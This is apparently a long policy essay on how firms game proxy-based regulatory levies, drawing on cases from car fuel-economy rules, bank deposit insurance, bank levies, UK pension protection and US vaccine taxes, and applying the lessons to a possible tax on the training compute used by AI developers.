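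Shavell's tax gave firms no reason to take precautions. A levy that rewards one precaution avoids that problem, but it can lead firms to skip others they would have taken without it. Similarly, banks that pay for measured risks can move into unmeasured ones.

### Thresholds and heavier cars

A threshold gives firms near it a particularly cheap way to reduce what they owe. Suppose that operating at a size s below its ideal size x costs a firm (x − s)²/2 thousand dollars a year, and that the state charges $50,000 a year to every firm of size 100 or more. A firm with an ideal size of 105 can shrink to just under 100 at a cost of about $12,500 a year. Every firm with an ideal size between 100 and 110 will do the same, leaving many firms just below 100 and none between 100 and 110, a pattern economists call bunching. These firms have become only slightly smaller, and firms with an ideal size above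 110 pay the charge without changing anything.

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) cites research finding that American livestock farms downsized to stay below the size at which federal rules become stricter. But a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts sufficiently small firms in polluted counties, found firms locating in other counties and no evidence that they had manipulated their size.

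Ito and Sallee's own evidence comes from Japan, where each car's fuel-economy target depended on its weight and fell in steps as weight rose. At 1,520 kilograms, for example, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5. A carmaker whose model weighed slightly less than that could either improve the engine or add a few kilograms. The rules were meant to spare makers of large cars much higher compliance costs, but they also gave carmakers a financial reason to add weight.

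The data cover every new model version sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 a year. Ito and Sallee estimate how many versions there would have been at each weight if the target had not depended on weight. They do this by grouping the versions into 10-kilogram bands and fitting a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps. Under the rules in force until 2008, they find 285 more versions at 1,520 kilograms than expected, or 3.75 times the expected number. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters of cars moved with them. A change in buyers' tastes is unlikely to explain a sudden shift from one set of exact weights to another.

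Ito and Sallee estimate that, in response to the rules, carmakers made about 10 per cent of cars heavier by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the policy's aim, and they are more likely to kill people outside them. Using an American estimate of that extra danger and a value of $9.3 million per life, Ito and Sallee put the cost at about $2,000 per affected car. With about 10 per cent of 5 million new cars affected each year, the total is about $1 billion annually.

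The $1 billion figure is rough because, without sales data, it assumes that affected versions sell as well as others. The estimate of added weight is conservative, however, because it assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

The weight steps may still have been better than one target for all cars. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets are more efficient than a single target if carmakers cannot trade compliance credits, because they bring carmakers' compliance costs closer together. A single target with trading is more efficient than either, and gives carmakers no reason to add weight.

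### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Cars in Japan did become heavier. European carmakers had the cheaper option of changing the test result while leaving the car much as it was.

The European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars in 2007, passed it into law in 2009 and phased in enforcement from 2012 to 2015. No carmaker met the limit when it was announced, and had their cars stayed the same, the average fine would have been €1,250 per car. Several member states also began to tax cars by their official emissions. The limit and the taxes both relied on a laboratory test that carmakers paid outside facilities to run. Testers could tape over the seams of the car, remove the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres.

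*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares the official ratings with the fuel drivers actually used. The data come from a Dutch company whose fuel cards record how much fuel a driver buys and the odometer reading the driver enters at the pump. Without the unreliable entries, the data cover 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers of more than 2,500 types of car.

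Cars released around 1998 used about 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 per cent more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 litres after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65 per cent of the measured improvement since the policies began was false.

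The rules covered every carmaker, so there is no unregulated group for comparison, and the case for gaming rests largely on timing. Most of the drivers had company cars and may drive differently from other people, but that would explain a widening gap only if their driving had changed relative to other people's. When Reynaert and Sallee allow for the model, fuel type, season and distance driven, the gap still grows by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on the method.

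The gap between rated and actual emissions widened at every carmaker examined, but it did not become more uneven among models released in the same year. If every rating is too low by a similar percentage, the ratings still put cars in roughly the right order, and a regulator who knows the percentage can raise the levy rate to compensate. Gaming would do more damage if it lowered only the dirtiest cars' ratings.

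Europe has since replaced the test, but a gap has opened again. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, calculated that official figures differed from drivers' own reports by 8 per cent in 2018 and 14.1 per cent in 2022 (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and electricity. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, their emissions on the road in 2023 were about five times the official figure, mainly because the test assumes people drive on electricity more than they do.

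### Is a gamed levy better than none?

If each of the four firms in the table lowers its recorded proxy value by 1 without becoming any safer, every levy falls by $1.40 and the total loss rises from $14.10 to $18.00. That is still slightly below the $19 under a flat levy and far below the $51 with no levy. If the regulator finds out, it can add $1.40 to every bill and bring the loss back to $14.10.

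The loss is larger when firms game the proxy unevenly. If only firm C games, lowering its recorded value from 3 to 1, it pays $1.90 per unit while each unit does $9 of harm, and the loss is about $30. Ignoring the proxy and charging every firm $4 would have been better, but the gamed levy is still better than no levy.

In the linear example, charging a firm anything up to twice the harm it does per unit is better than charging it nothing. A firm that manipulates the proxy to lower its bill still pays something for each unit, so it does less of the activity than it would without the levy. Firm B, however, pays $3.30 for $1 of harm, so society would lose less if it paid nothing. Overcharging safe firms can therefore do more damage than letting dangerous ones underpay.

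These results leave out what the firms spend on gaming. Firm C would save $18.80 from the lower levy, so it would be willing to spend nearly that much on consultants and test engineers. If it did, the total loss would be almost $49 and the levy would hardly be worth having. Gaming with tape and tyre pumps wastes much less. In simulations of the European car market, Reynaert and Sallee find that buyers gain from gaming when the rules are strict, because carmakers save money and pass some of it on in lower prices. This holds for buyers who believe the false ratings. The finding leaves out everyone else harmed by the emissions, and Reynaert and Sallee accept that gaming cannot help society as a whole unless the rules were too strict.

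The levy must also not make each unit of the activity much more dangerous. A $4 levy on firm D reduces its activity from 10 units to 6. If the firm also abandons precautions that the levy does not reward, and the harm per unit rises from $4 to more than $6.67, total harm is greater than without the levy. A moderate loss of precaution would not raise harm that much, but a levy might if it encourages the dangerous feature itself, as the Japanese rules encouraged weight.

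Car regulation offers some support for using imperfect measures. About a third of the measured improvement in Europe was real, although some of it might have happened without the rules. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, likewise finds that carmakers cut official emissions by 14 per cent through a mixture of new technology and gaming. The United States limits the air pollution that new cars may emit per mile, which again ignores how far each car will travel. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, consider a direct tax on that pollution technologically infeasible. But they report that new American cars' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99 per cent since the limits began in 1967.

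A regulator that knows about the gaming also has to be able to correct the measure. The European Union scheduled changes for 2025 and 2027 to bring the ratings of plug-in hybrids closer to their real emissions. Carmakers have pressed it to leave the ratings alone, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

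## What happened when regulators tried to charge for risk?

Bank failures, employer bankruptcies and vaccine injuries are closer to rare catastrophes than car emissions are, because cars emit something every time they are driven, while most banks, employers and doses never cause a loss. Governments have charged for all three risks. In the United States and Britain, they later stopped varying the charge with risk, for a decade in one case and indefinitely in two others. In Europe the charge stayed, but banks moved some of their risk to where the levy did not apply.

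### American bank deposits

For nearly sixty years, every bank the FDIC insured paid the same rate, which began at about 8.3 cents a year for every $100 of deposits (8.3 basis points). Bank failures in the 1980s ran down the insurance fund, and in 1991 Congress ordered the agency to charge riskier banks more (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*).

The FDIC kept domestic deposits as the base, but from 1993 it set each bank's rate using a nine-cell grid based on capital and examiners' ratings. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The FDIC included the capital ratio because a weak bank could raise it and get a lower premium straight away. The ratings, which government examiners give each bank, run from 1 for the strongest to 5 for the weakest. The FDIC included them because examiners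 learn things that a bank's published accounts leave out.

| Capital | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 (0.77%) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
| Adequately capitalised | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

*Yearly premium in basis points, 1993–1995, with the share of banks that failed within five years in brackets. The failure rates use data from 1985 to 2000. For the years before the grid existed, the FDIC worked out which cell each bank would have been in.*

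A bank with $1 billion of deposits paid $2.3 million a year if it was in the best risk category and $3.1 million if it was in the worst. Banks in the worst category paid about a third more, but they failed 37 times as often.

If a failure costs the fund 10 per cent of the bank's deposits, and failures are spread evenly over the five years, the expected loss is about 1.5 basis points a year in the best cell and 58 in the worst. On those assumptions, the safest banks paid fifteen times their expected loss and the weakest paid about half of theirs.

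The FDIC knew the range was too narrow. But it had to refill the fund to 1.25 per cent of insured deposits, and most banks were in the best cell, so most of the money had to come from them. It also feared that much higher premiums would harm banks that were already struggling. A premium that pushed a weak bank into failure would have cost the fund more than it raised. Any levy on insolvency risk has this problem, because those who should be charged most are the least able to pay.

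The agency also considered a cheaper class for exceptionally safe banks. It received 108 letters about the idea, most of them in favour, but the writers did not agree on which banks should qualify.

In 1996, with the deposit insurance fund at or near its target, Congress prohibited the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks for as long as the target was met. For almost ten years, more than 95 per cent of banks paid nothing. The rest paid between 3 and 27 basis points. Banks therefore still had a reason to stay out of the worse risk categories, but a bank already in the best one saved nothing by becoming safer. More than 1,100 new banks took in $262 billion of deposits without ever paying a premium. For most banks in that decade, the premium depended almost entirely on how full the fund was, which does not affect a bank's chance of failing.

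### Better models, and a bank that still failed

Congress lifted the prohibition in 2006. The FDIC then merged the nine cells into four categories and, for the first time, charged different rates within the best category, from 5 to 7 basis points.

For small banks, the FDIC did this with a statistical model. The model predicted the chance that examiners would downgrade a bank to 3 or worse within a year, rather than the chance that it would fail, because very few banks had failed in the years before 2006. The predictors were the examiners' more detailed ratings and five financial ratios, such as the share of loans that were overdue. The FDIC left out the reserves that banks set aside for bad loans, because if bigger reserves had raised a bank's premium, the bank would have had a reason to set aside less.

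The financial crisis then tested the model. Among banks in the best category between 2007 and 2012, 0.51 per cent of the quarter with the lowest premiums failed within five years, compared with 4.57 per cent of the quarter with the highest. In the worst category, 60.6 per cent failed. The model used a proxy for failure, fitted to data from 1984 to 2005, and ranked these groups in the right order. The premiums were much less accurate, since those of the lowest and highest quarters in the best category differed by at most 2 basis points while their failure rates differed ninefold. The FDIC doubled the spread in 2009.

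Because premiums were charged on deposits, a bank could also lower its premium by replacing some deposits with secured borrowing, which is backed by particular assets. The bank would be just as likely to fail, and the FDIC would lose more if it did, because secured lenders are paid from those assets first. The agency added a surcharge for heavy secured borrowing in 2009. Congress then changed the base for premiums from deposits to total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything a bank owes. The FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011) put this change into effect and set new rates to raise about the same revenue as before.

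The change moved more of the bill to large banks, which rely less on domestic deposits. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had held 80 per cent of the industry's assets, and their share of premiums rose from 70 per cent to about 80 per cent. A Bank for International Settlements study, cited by Garnett and colleagues, found that American banks, especially large ones, moved from volatile wholesale funding to more stable deposits. American branches of foreign banks, which the new base did not cover, did not make this shift. Many other banking rules changed in the same period, but the comparison with foreign branches makes it likely that the new base was at least part of the cause.

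Too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to build a statistical model of failure from them. For its 2011 scorecard, the agency therefore used its staff's ranking of large banks by risk at the end of 2009, with banks that had failed or needed significant government support ranked as the riskiest. It then looked for measures that would have predicted the ranking up to three years earlier. On data from 2006, the new measures predicted it more than twice as well as the old ones. This is limited evidence that the new measures can predict risk, because the FDIC had chosen them for their fit to this ranking, and had drawn up the ranking after the crisis showed which banks were weak. The FDIC also tested the measures against actual failures and rescues, and found that they were generally statistically significant predictors.

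By 2016 the FDIC had data on hundreds of small-bank failures and could estimate a bank's chance of failure directly. It compared the old and new methods using an accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every bank that failed was ranked riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 if the ranking was no better than chance. For 2006, just before the crisis, the new method scored 0.70 and the old one 0.35. For 2009, when the trouble was obvious, they scored 0.94 and 0.90. The new method had the benefit of hindsight, because the FDIC estimated its model on data that included the crisis.

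Silicon Valley Bank, a large Californian bank, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw. Its deposit insurance premium depended partly on examiners' ratings. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision found that examiners had noticed weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but were still preparing to downgrade its rating for that risk when it collapsed. The part of a premium that depends on ratings cannot rise until the ratings worsen. Premiums were also not designed to warn the public. The 1993 rules restricted disclosure of a bank's risk class because the class was based partly on confidential examinations.

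When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed the same weekend, the government protected all their depositors, including those with more than the insured limit. The FDIC recovered the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors through a special assessment on other banks. It charged each banking group the same rate on its uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, with the first $5 billion exempt. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to run, so the charge had some connection to the risk. But the FDIC announced it after the deposits had been counted, so it could influence banks only by making them expect another one.

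### European bank borrowing

Bank failure rates show that the FDIC could tell risky banks from safe ones, but not whether its premiums made any bank more careful. Europe provides a better test of that, because some countries introduced a levy and others did not.

Between 2009 and 2012, 14 of the 27 countries then in the European Union introduced bank levies. Eleven of the levies were charged on some measure of what a bank owed, usually its total liabilities minus the owners' capital and insured deposits. The levies were meant partly to raise revenue and partly to act as Pigouvian taxes, which charge for harm to others. A bank that borrows more has less of its owners' money to absorb losses, and when it fails, taxpayers, other banks and businesses bear much of the cost. The Netherlands and the UK charged less for debts that ran longer than a year, which are less exposed to a sudden loss of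 confidence.

*Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015) is the main study of the results. It covers more than 2,700 banks from 2004 to 2012 and compares changes at banks that faced a levy with changes at banks of similar size elsewhere. It leaves out banks in France, Hungary and Slovenia because those countries' levies did not fall on borrowing. It treats Austria as having no levy because Austria charged banks for 2011 to 2013 based on their 2010 balance sheets, which they could no longer change.

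Some governments charged large banks a higher rate, so a bank could lower its rate by shrinking. Comparing banks by the rates they paid would therefore not isolate the levy's effect, because the banks' behaviour also affected those rates. Devereux and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the rate each bank would have faced if it had stayed as it was before the levy.

Banks that faced the levy responded by raising their ratio of equity (the owners' money) to total assets by about 1.3 percentage points. They did so mainly by adding equity, and there was no sign that they cut lending. But they also bought riskier assets. International banking rules give each type of asset a risk weight, which is low for safe government bonds and higher for most business loans. The average risk weight of these banks' assets rose by about 4 percentage points.

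The two changes work against each other because the rules measure a bank's safety by its capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. Take a bank with the sample's average figures, and treat equity as its only capital. It has €9 of equity for every €100 of assets, and an average risk weight of 64 per cent:

- Before the levy, the capital ratio is 9 ÷ 64, or 14.1 per cent.
- With the extra equity alone, it would be 10.3 ÷ 64, or 16.1 per cent.
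- With the extra equity and the riskier assets, it is 10.3 ÷ 68, or 15.1 per cent.

About half of the improvement has gone. In the paper's model, a bank balances the profit from taking risk against the danger of breaching the capital rules. The levy makes borrowing more expensive, so the bank uses more equity. This puts it further above the minimum, and it uses some of that room to hold riskier assets.

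Regulators' risk weights are a doubtful measure of risk, since many banks calculate their own and have a reason to understate them. Other measures mostly give similar results. For about 120 banks with listed shares, a levy at Germany's top rate of 0.06 per cent reduced daily share-price volatility by about a tenth, which suggests that total risk fell. Banks that faced a levy also wrote off more bad loans, which suggests that they were lending to riskier customers.

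The evidence that banks took more asset risk is stronger than the evidence that they became safer overall. When Devereux and colleagues compare only banks in the same part of Europe, to account for the debt crisis in the south, the riskier assets cancel out all the benefit of the extra equity.

The effect also differed between strong and weak banks. Banks with capital above the median in 2008, before the levies, became safer. Those below the median raised less new equity and took on more asset risk, and most of the tests show little or no reduction in their total risk. The model predicts this for banks that expect a government rescue, because their lenders do not worry much about being repaid and so do not charge them for taking risks. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Devereux and colleagues (2019) conclude that any reduction in total risk was concentrated among banks that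 posed little or no threat to financial stability.

The bank's response resembles that of the plant that inspected more valves and looked for fewer unknown faults, but the plant was short of time or attention. The bank had a level of risk that suited it, and when one kind of risk became more expensive, it took more of another. A levy on AI developers that covered only one source of danger could likewise lead them to take more risk elsewhere.

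Devereux and colleagues propose charging for both kinds of risk. The European Union was already moving towards this, with legislation requiring every member state to charge banks according to their borrowing and several other measures of risk. But many national levies stayed simple. According to a 2021 Tax Foundation list, the Netherlands and the UK still charged banks for their liabilities, while Poland charged 0.44 per cent of a bank's total assets, whether safe or risky.

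### British pension schemes

Britain's Pension Protection Fund (PPF) had a levy that came closer than any of these to the textbook formula. The fund pays pensions when an employer becomes insolvent and has left too little money in its defined benefit scheme, the kind that promises a set income in retirement. The main part of the levy was

underfunding × the employer's chance of insolvency × a scaling factor

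The first two terms gave the expected harm to the fund. The scaling factor adjusted everyone's bill so that the fund raised the total it needed.

Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £100 million and holds assets of £80 million, and its employer has a 1 per cent chance of becoming insolvent in the next year. The expected loss is 1 per cent of the £20 million shortfall, or £200,000, which is also the levy if the scaling factor is 1. The PPF capped the levies of the weakest schemes for much the same reason that the FDIC kept its range narrow.

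The fund could get each scheme's underfunding from its valuation, but it had to buy estimates of the employer's chance of insolvency. It used scores from the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet, switched to Experian in 2015 to use a model designed for employers with pension schemes, and returned to Dun & Bradstreet in 2020. Credit agencies can produce such scores because thousands of companies become insolvent every year, and most of them have filed accounts beforehand.

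Employers and trustees could reduce the levy in several ways, and the fund's website still has a page called "Historic ways to reduce the levy". According to the law firm A&O Shearman's bulletin *UK Pensions* (2026), schemes could certify extra contributions that the employer had made to reduce the deficit, as well as contingent assets, which are guarantees or property that the scheme can claim if the employer fails.

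In the example, each of the following would cut the levy from £200,000 to £100,000:

- The employer pays £10 million into the scheme, halving the underfunding. The pensions are safer and the fund's possible loss is £10 million smaller.
- The parent company guarantees £10 million. This costs nothing at the time, but it protects the fund only if the parent can still pay when its subsidiary has failed, and companies in the same group often fail together.
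- The employer's score improves enough to halve its estimated chance of insolvency. The company may have paid off debts, or it may have corrected a mistake in its records. It may also have found a way of presenting its accounts that the scoring model happens to favour.

The third option could be by far the cheapest. An employer that spent £20,000 on an adviser to improve its score would recover the money in less than three months, while one that paid in £10 million would save £100,000 a year. The formula was sound, but a company could still lower its bill without making anyone's pension safer.

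The PPF no longer charges this levy. In October 2026, it announced that about 4,800 conventional schemes (those with a substantive employer behind them) would pay nothing in 2027/28, the third year in a row without a levy (Professional Pensions, *PPF confirms zero levy for 2027/28 and one-year pause to ACS levy*, 2026). The fund attributes the decision to its financial position and holds reserves against future claims.

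The Pension Schemes Act 2026 made this possible. Corporate Adviser's *PFF sets zero levy for 2026/27* reports that earlier legislation had kept the fund's board from reducing or removing the levy. The board could not raise the levy by more than a quarter from one year to the next, so a levy of zero could never have risen again.

Part of the system for measuring the risk has closed as well. Dun & Bradstreet's portal for insolvency scores shut on 1 April 2026, and schemes no longer submit certificates for contingent assets, though they must still report their valuations. An employer nearing insolvency with an underfunded scheme now pays no more to the PPF than a sound one, although other pension rules still apply to it.

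This happened to American banks in 1996. Both levies existed to fill a fund, and once the fund was full, regulators had no reason to keep collecting the money, so the incentive to be careful ended too. A levy meant only to discourage risk, with its revenue going to the treasury, would have no such stopping point. But regulators could not defend it with the argument that persuaded banks and employers to accept these charges, that the money pays for losses in their own industry.

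The PPF had also kept a separate levy for schemes without a substantive employer. Most of these are expected to be "superfunds", commercial ventures that take over schemes from employers and replace the employer's backing with investors' capital. The PPF can't base this levy on the employer's chance of insolvency, because the employer has gone. There are only a few such schemes and they have little history, so their risk is hard to measure, a problem the conventional levy avoided. The PPF has paused the separate levy for a year while it reviews how to calculate it.

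### American vaccines

Since 1988, the United States has compensated people injured by childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. The money comes from a tax on each dose. At first, the rate depended on the injuries each vaccine was expected to cause.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose until August 1997 | Tax per dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) | $4.56 | $2.25 |
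| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus only (DT) | $0.06 | $1.50 |

The old rates, recorded in the U.S. Code (2010), imply very different levels of danger. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* puts the average injury award at about $690,000. At that average, $4.56 a dose would pay for one award in every 150,000 doses, and 6 cents would pay for one in every 11.5 million. The calculation is rough because the average covers all vaccines, but it shows how small the chances of injury were. A regulator can estimate chances this small only because doctors give millions of doses a year.

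In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax on DTP and MMR halved, while the tax on DT rose twenty-five-fold. The number of diseases a vaccine prevents has little to do with how dangerous the vaccine is. DTP and MMR are now taxed the same because each prevents three diseases, and polio vaccine is taxed a third as much because it prevents one.

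According to FindLaw, the risks had become harder to assess because the recommended schedule of vaccinations had changed, manufacturers were combining more vaccines in one injection, and the government was adding new vaccines to the programme. Each of these changes makes a rate based on past injuries less reliable. When the schedule changes, children receive a dose at a different age or for a second time. A combined injection may not cause the same number of injuries as the same vaccines given separately. A new vaccine has no record outside clinical trials, which are usually too small to reveal an injury that occurs once in 100,000 doses.

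The government had decided to cover vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium that causes meningitis, but coverage could not begin until Congress set a tax for them. Under the old approach, setting the tax would have required an estimate of how many people each vaccine would injure. The flat tax needed no such estimate, and coverage started the day after the president signed the law.

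Knowledge about the older vaccines was also changing. In 1995, after a scientific review, the government removed two conditions from the list of injuries it presumed DTP had caused, and added chronic arthritis for vaccines containing rubella. These decisions changed how much the fund could expect to pay in awards, but only Congress could adjust the tax rates because they were set by statute.

The old tax rates seem to have matched the vaccines' risks poorly, either from the start or later. By July 1997, MMR and its components accounted for 14 per cent of all claims and polio vaccine for 10 per cent, yet the tax per dose was fifteen times as high for MMR. The comparison is crude, because not every claim leads to an award and children receive more doses of polio vaccine than of MMR, but awards would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap.

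The government could also afford to cut the tax. *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* (1997), an article published by Relias Media, says that the programme had dealt with most of its backlog of older cases, so the fund could support itself on a lower tax. President Clinton's budget had proposed a flat 51 cents a dose. The fund's finances explain why the tax could be cut, but the government could have cut every rate by the same proportion. The difficulty of assessing the risks better explains why it made the tax flat.

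The country probably lost little by giving up the risk-based rates. They had not rewarded safer products within a category: DTaP, the newer form of DTP, causes fewer reactions but carried the same $4.56 tax. Manufacturers passed the tax on to their customers, including state governments, who were not going to buy polio vaccine instead of measles vaccine because it was cheaper. If the tax had led parents or states to buy fewer doses, more people would have caught measles and whooping cough. Vaccinating a child also protects other people, and a tax based only on harm to third parties would have left out this larger effect. The tax was mainly meant to pay for compensation, and a flat rate could do that equally well.

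### What an AI regulator would have to do without

These regulators had a lot of data. In *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing*, the FDIC simulated premiums and losses from 1950 to 2010 and calculated that a constant rate of 5.29 basis points on the new base would have kept its fund above zero throughout, even during two banking crises. Nobody could do a similar calculation for catastrophes caused by AI.

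Much of the advantage comes from the number of payers. Banks in the safest cell of the 1993 grid failed at a rate of about 0.15 per cent a year. With 5,000 such banks, seven or eight would fail every year, and a regulator would soon learn whether it had overestimated or underestimated the risk. If ten AI developers each had the same yearly chance of causing a disaster, the first disaster would come after 65 years on average, when none of the systems the regulator originally assessed would still be in use.

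When failures were scarce, the FDIC instead predicted downgrades of small banks and used its staff's ranking of large ones. An AI regulator could similarly use minor accidents or experts' rankings of developers. But the FDIC had reason to think that a downgrade was a step towards failure, because it had seen many banks go through both in the 1980s, and it could check this against the crisis after 2007. Without any catastrophes, nobody can tell whether developers with frequent minor accidents are also more likely to cause a major one. Nuclear power, with few operators and rare accidents, is a closer match for AI than banking is.

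The loss was also limited in each of these cases. The FDIC cannot lose more on a bank than the deposits it has to cover, and the PPF's loss on a scheme depends on the gap between the scheme's assets and the pensions it has promised. The vaccine programme pays no more than $250,000 for a death, plus legal costs. These regulators had to estimate how often losses would occur, but they could read the possible size of a loss from accounts or statutes. The possible size of a loss from AI is as uncertain as its probability.

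Bank regulators also have examiners with legal powers to inspect every bank, a common rating scale, and decades of records showing what became of banks with each rating. The FDIC considered examiners' judgment a sounder guide to risk than financial statements alone. A government could hire inspectors for AI developers, and there are few enough developers to inspect each one closely. But the inspectors would have no record of what a bad rating leads to, and building one would take a long time. Bank examiners have such a record, yet those at Silicon Valley Bank had still not lowered its rating for a weakness they first noticed in 2020.

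American officials gave up on separate rates for each vaccine because of three additional vaccines, the growing use of combined injections and a revised schedule. New products arrive faster in AI, where developers release new models every few months. A regulator that needed a fresh estimate of injuries for each model would always be charging for last year's models. It would need to base the charge on something it could measure on the day a model was trained.

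## Could AI developers be charged by the compute they use?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Developers know roughly how much a training run will take before it begins, so a regulator could know the amount by the time the model is trained, or earlier. A levy on compute would work much like a petrol duty, with a set charge per operation. Because the operations themselves do no harm, the levy would treat them as a proxy for what the model will be able to do, which is in turn a proxy for the harm it might cause.

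### How the state would count it

The European Union already makes developers count the compute they use for training, because its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also place other models in this category, according to its guidelines on the Act (2025). Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks. They can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

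The developer estimates the compute itself. It must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or is expected to, and the notice must include the estimate and the method used (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The guidelines describe two methods, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that developers may use any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent.

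The compute used to train a model can be estimated from the hardware or from the model itself. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 145 days, and each achieves 40 per cent of its maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Alternatively, training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text (a word or part of a word). A model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 42 trillion tokens, therefore also takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who knows the details of both the chips and the model can check one estimate against the other.

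A levy would need more accurate compute figures than the AI Act does. An error of 30 per cent changes a developer's duties under the Act only if the model is close to the threshold. At a rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer would owe $500 million for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the rules allow the true figure to be up to 30 per cent above the reported one, the developer can report 3.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP and pay $115 million less.

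Cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers, could help check how much compute developers report. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that the largest cloud companies already record how much compute a customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. The tax authority could compare those records with the developer's return. Some developers own their data centres, however. Irwin and colleagues would give these companies the same duties as cloud companies, but the records and the return would then come from the same company.

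### What makes compute attractive

A training run that uses 100,000 chips for 145 days is hard to hide. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $700 million, and the chips occupy large buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Few companies can pay for such a run, so the tax authority would have few accounts to audit.

The state could also collect a compute levy early. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers may have to notify the European Commission while still planning a training run, because they allocate the compute for large models in advance. A levy on sales would come much later and would not apply to models that developers kept for their own use.

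Compute also gives some indication of a model's capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite experiments in which the performance of AI models rose steadily with compute, following a power law. Among developers with similar methods, the one that uses ten times as much compute will usually get the more capable model.

A further reason to prefer a tax to other kinds of regulation is that it can be easier to pass in the United States. As Faivre and Cen explain, Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster.

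### Taxes on AI that have other purposes

Several compute and token taxes under discussion in 2026 would do little about catastrophes, because their purpose is to raise revenue, protect jobs or recover energy costs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals to tax AI chips, robots and tokens, and considers paying out the proceeds as a basic income.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how governments could replace the revenue they would lose if AI displaced workers. They class a compute tax as a tax on capital, which discourages investment, and consider it only a secondary option while people remain the main consumers. They prefer taxing AI services sold to final users. They think a compute tax might become more important if AI systems came to own and reinvest much of the economy's wealth. Even then, they advise exempting AI development,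 which would be the main target of a levy on catastrophic risk.

In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood say a compute tax "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". That is a reasonable objection to a tax meant only to raise money, but it is less persuasive if each new AI system carries a small chance of destroying the country, a risk that steelworks did not pose. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI developer that would owe such a tax, although the article states that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

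Irwin and colleagues also want to protect public revenue and reduce inequality. They propose charging AI companies a percentage of what they bill customers for tokens, with an exemption for sales to other businesses. A developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own laboratories would owe nothing.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres, tied to the energy they use. Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, quotes her as writing that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Warren wants to help households with rising electricity bills. Energy is a sensible base for that purpose, because a data centre of a given size puts about the same strain on the grid whether it trains a frontier model or answers routine questions. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data centres' electricity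 use, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first of its kind in the United States.

The best-known criticisms of compute taxes are mostly aimed at these purposes. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has opposed taxes on machinery and software since at least 2020. ITIF expects a compute tax to slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad, while doing little for the tax base. It calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57 per cent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and it thinks mass unemployment is extremely unlikely. Even if ITIF is right about revenue and unemployment, neither point affects the chance of a catastrophe.

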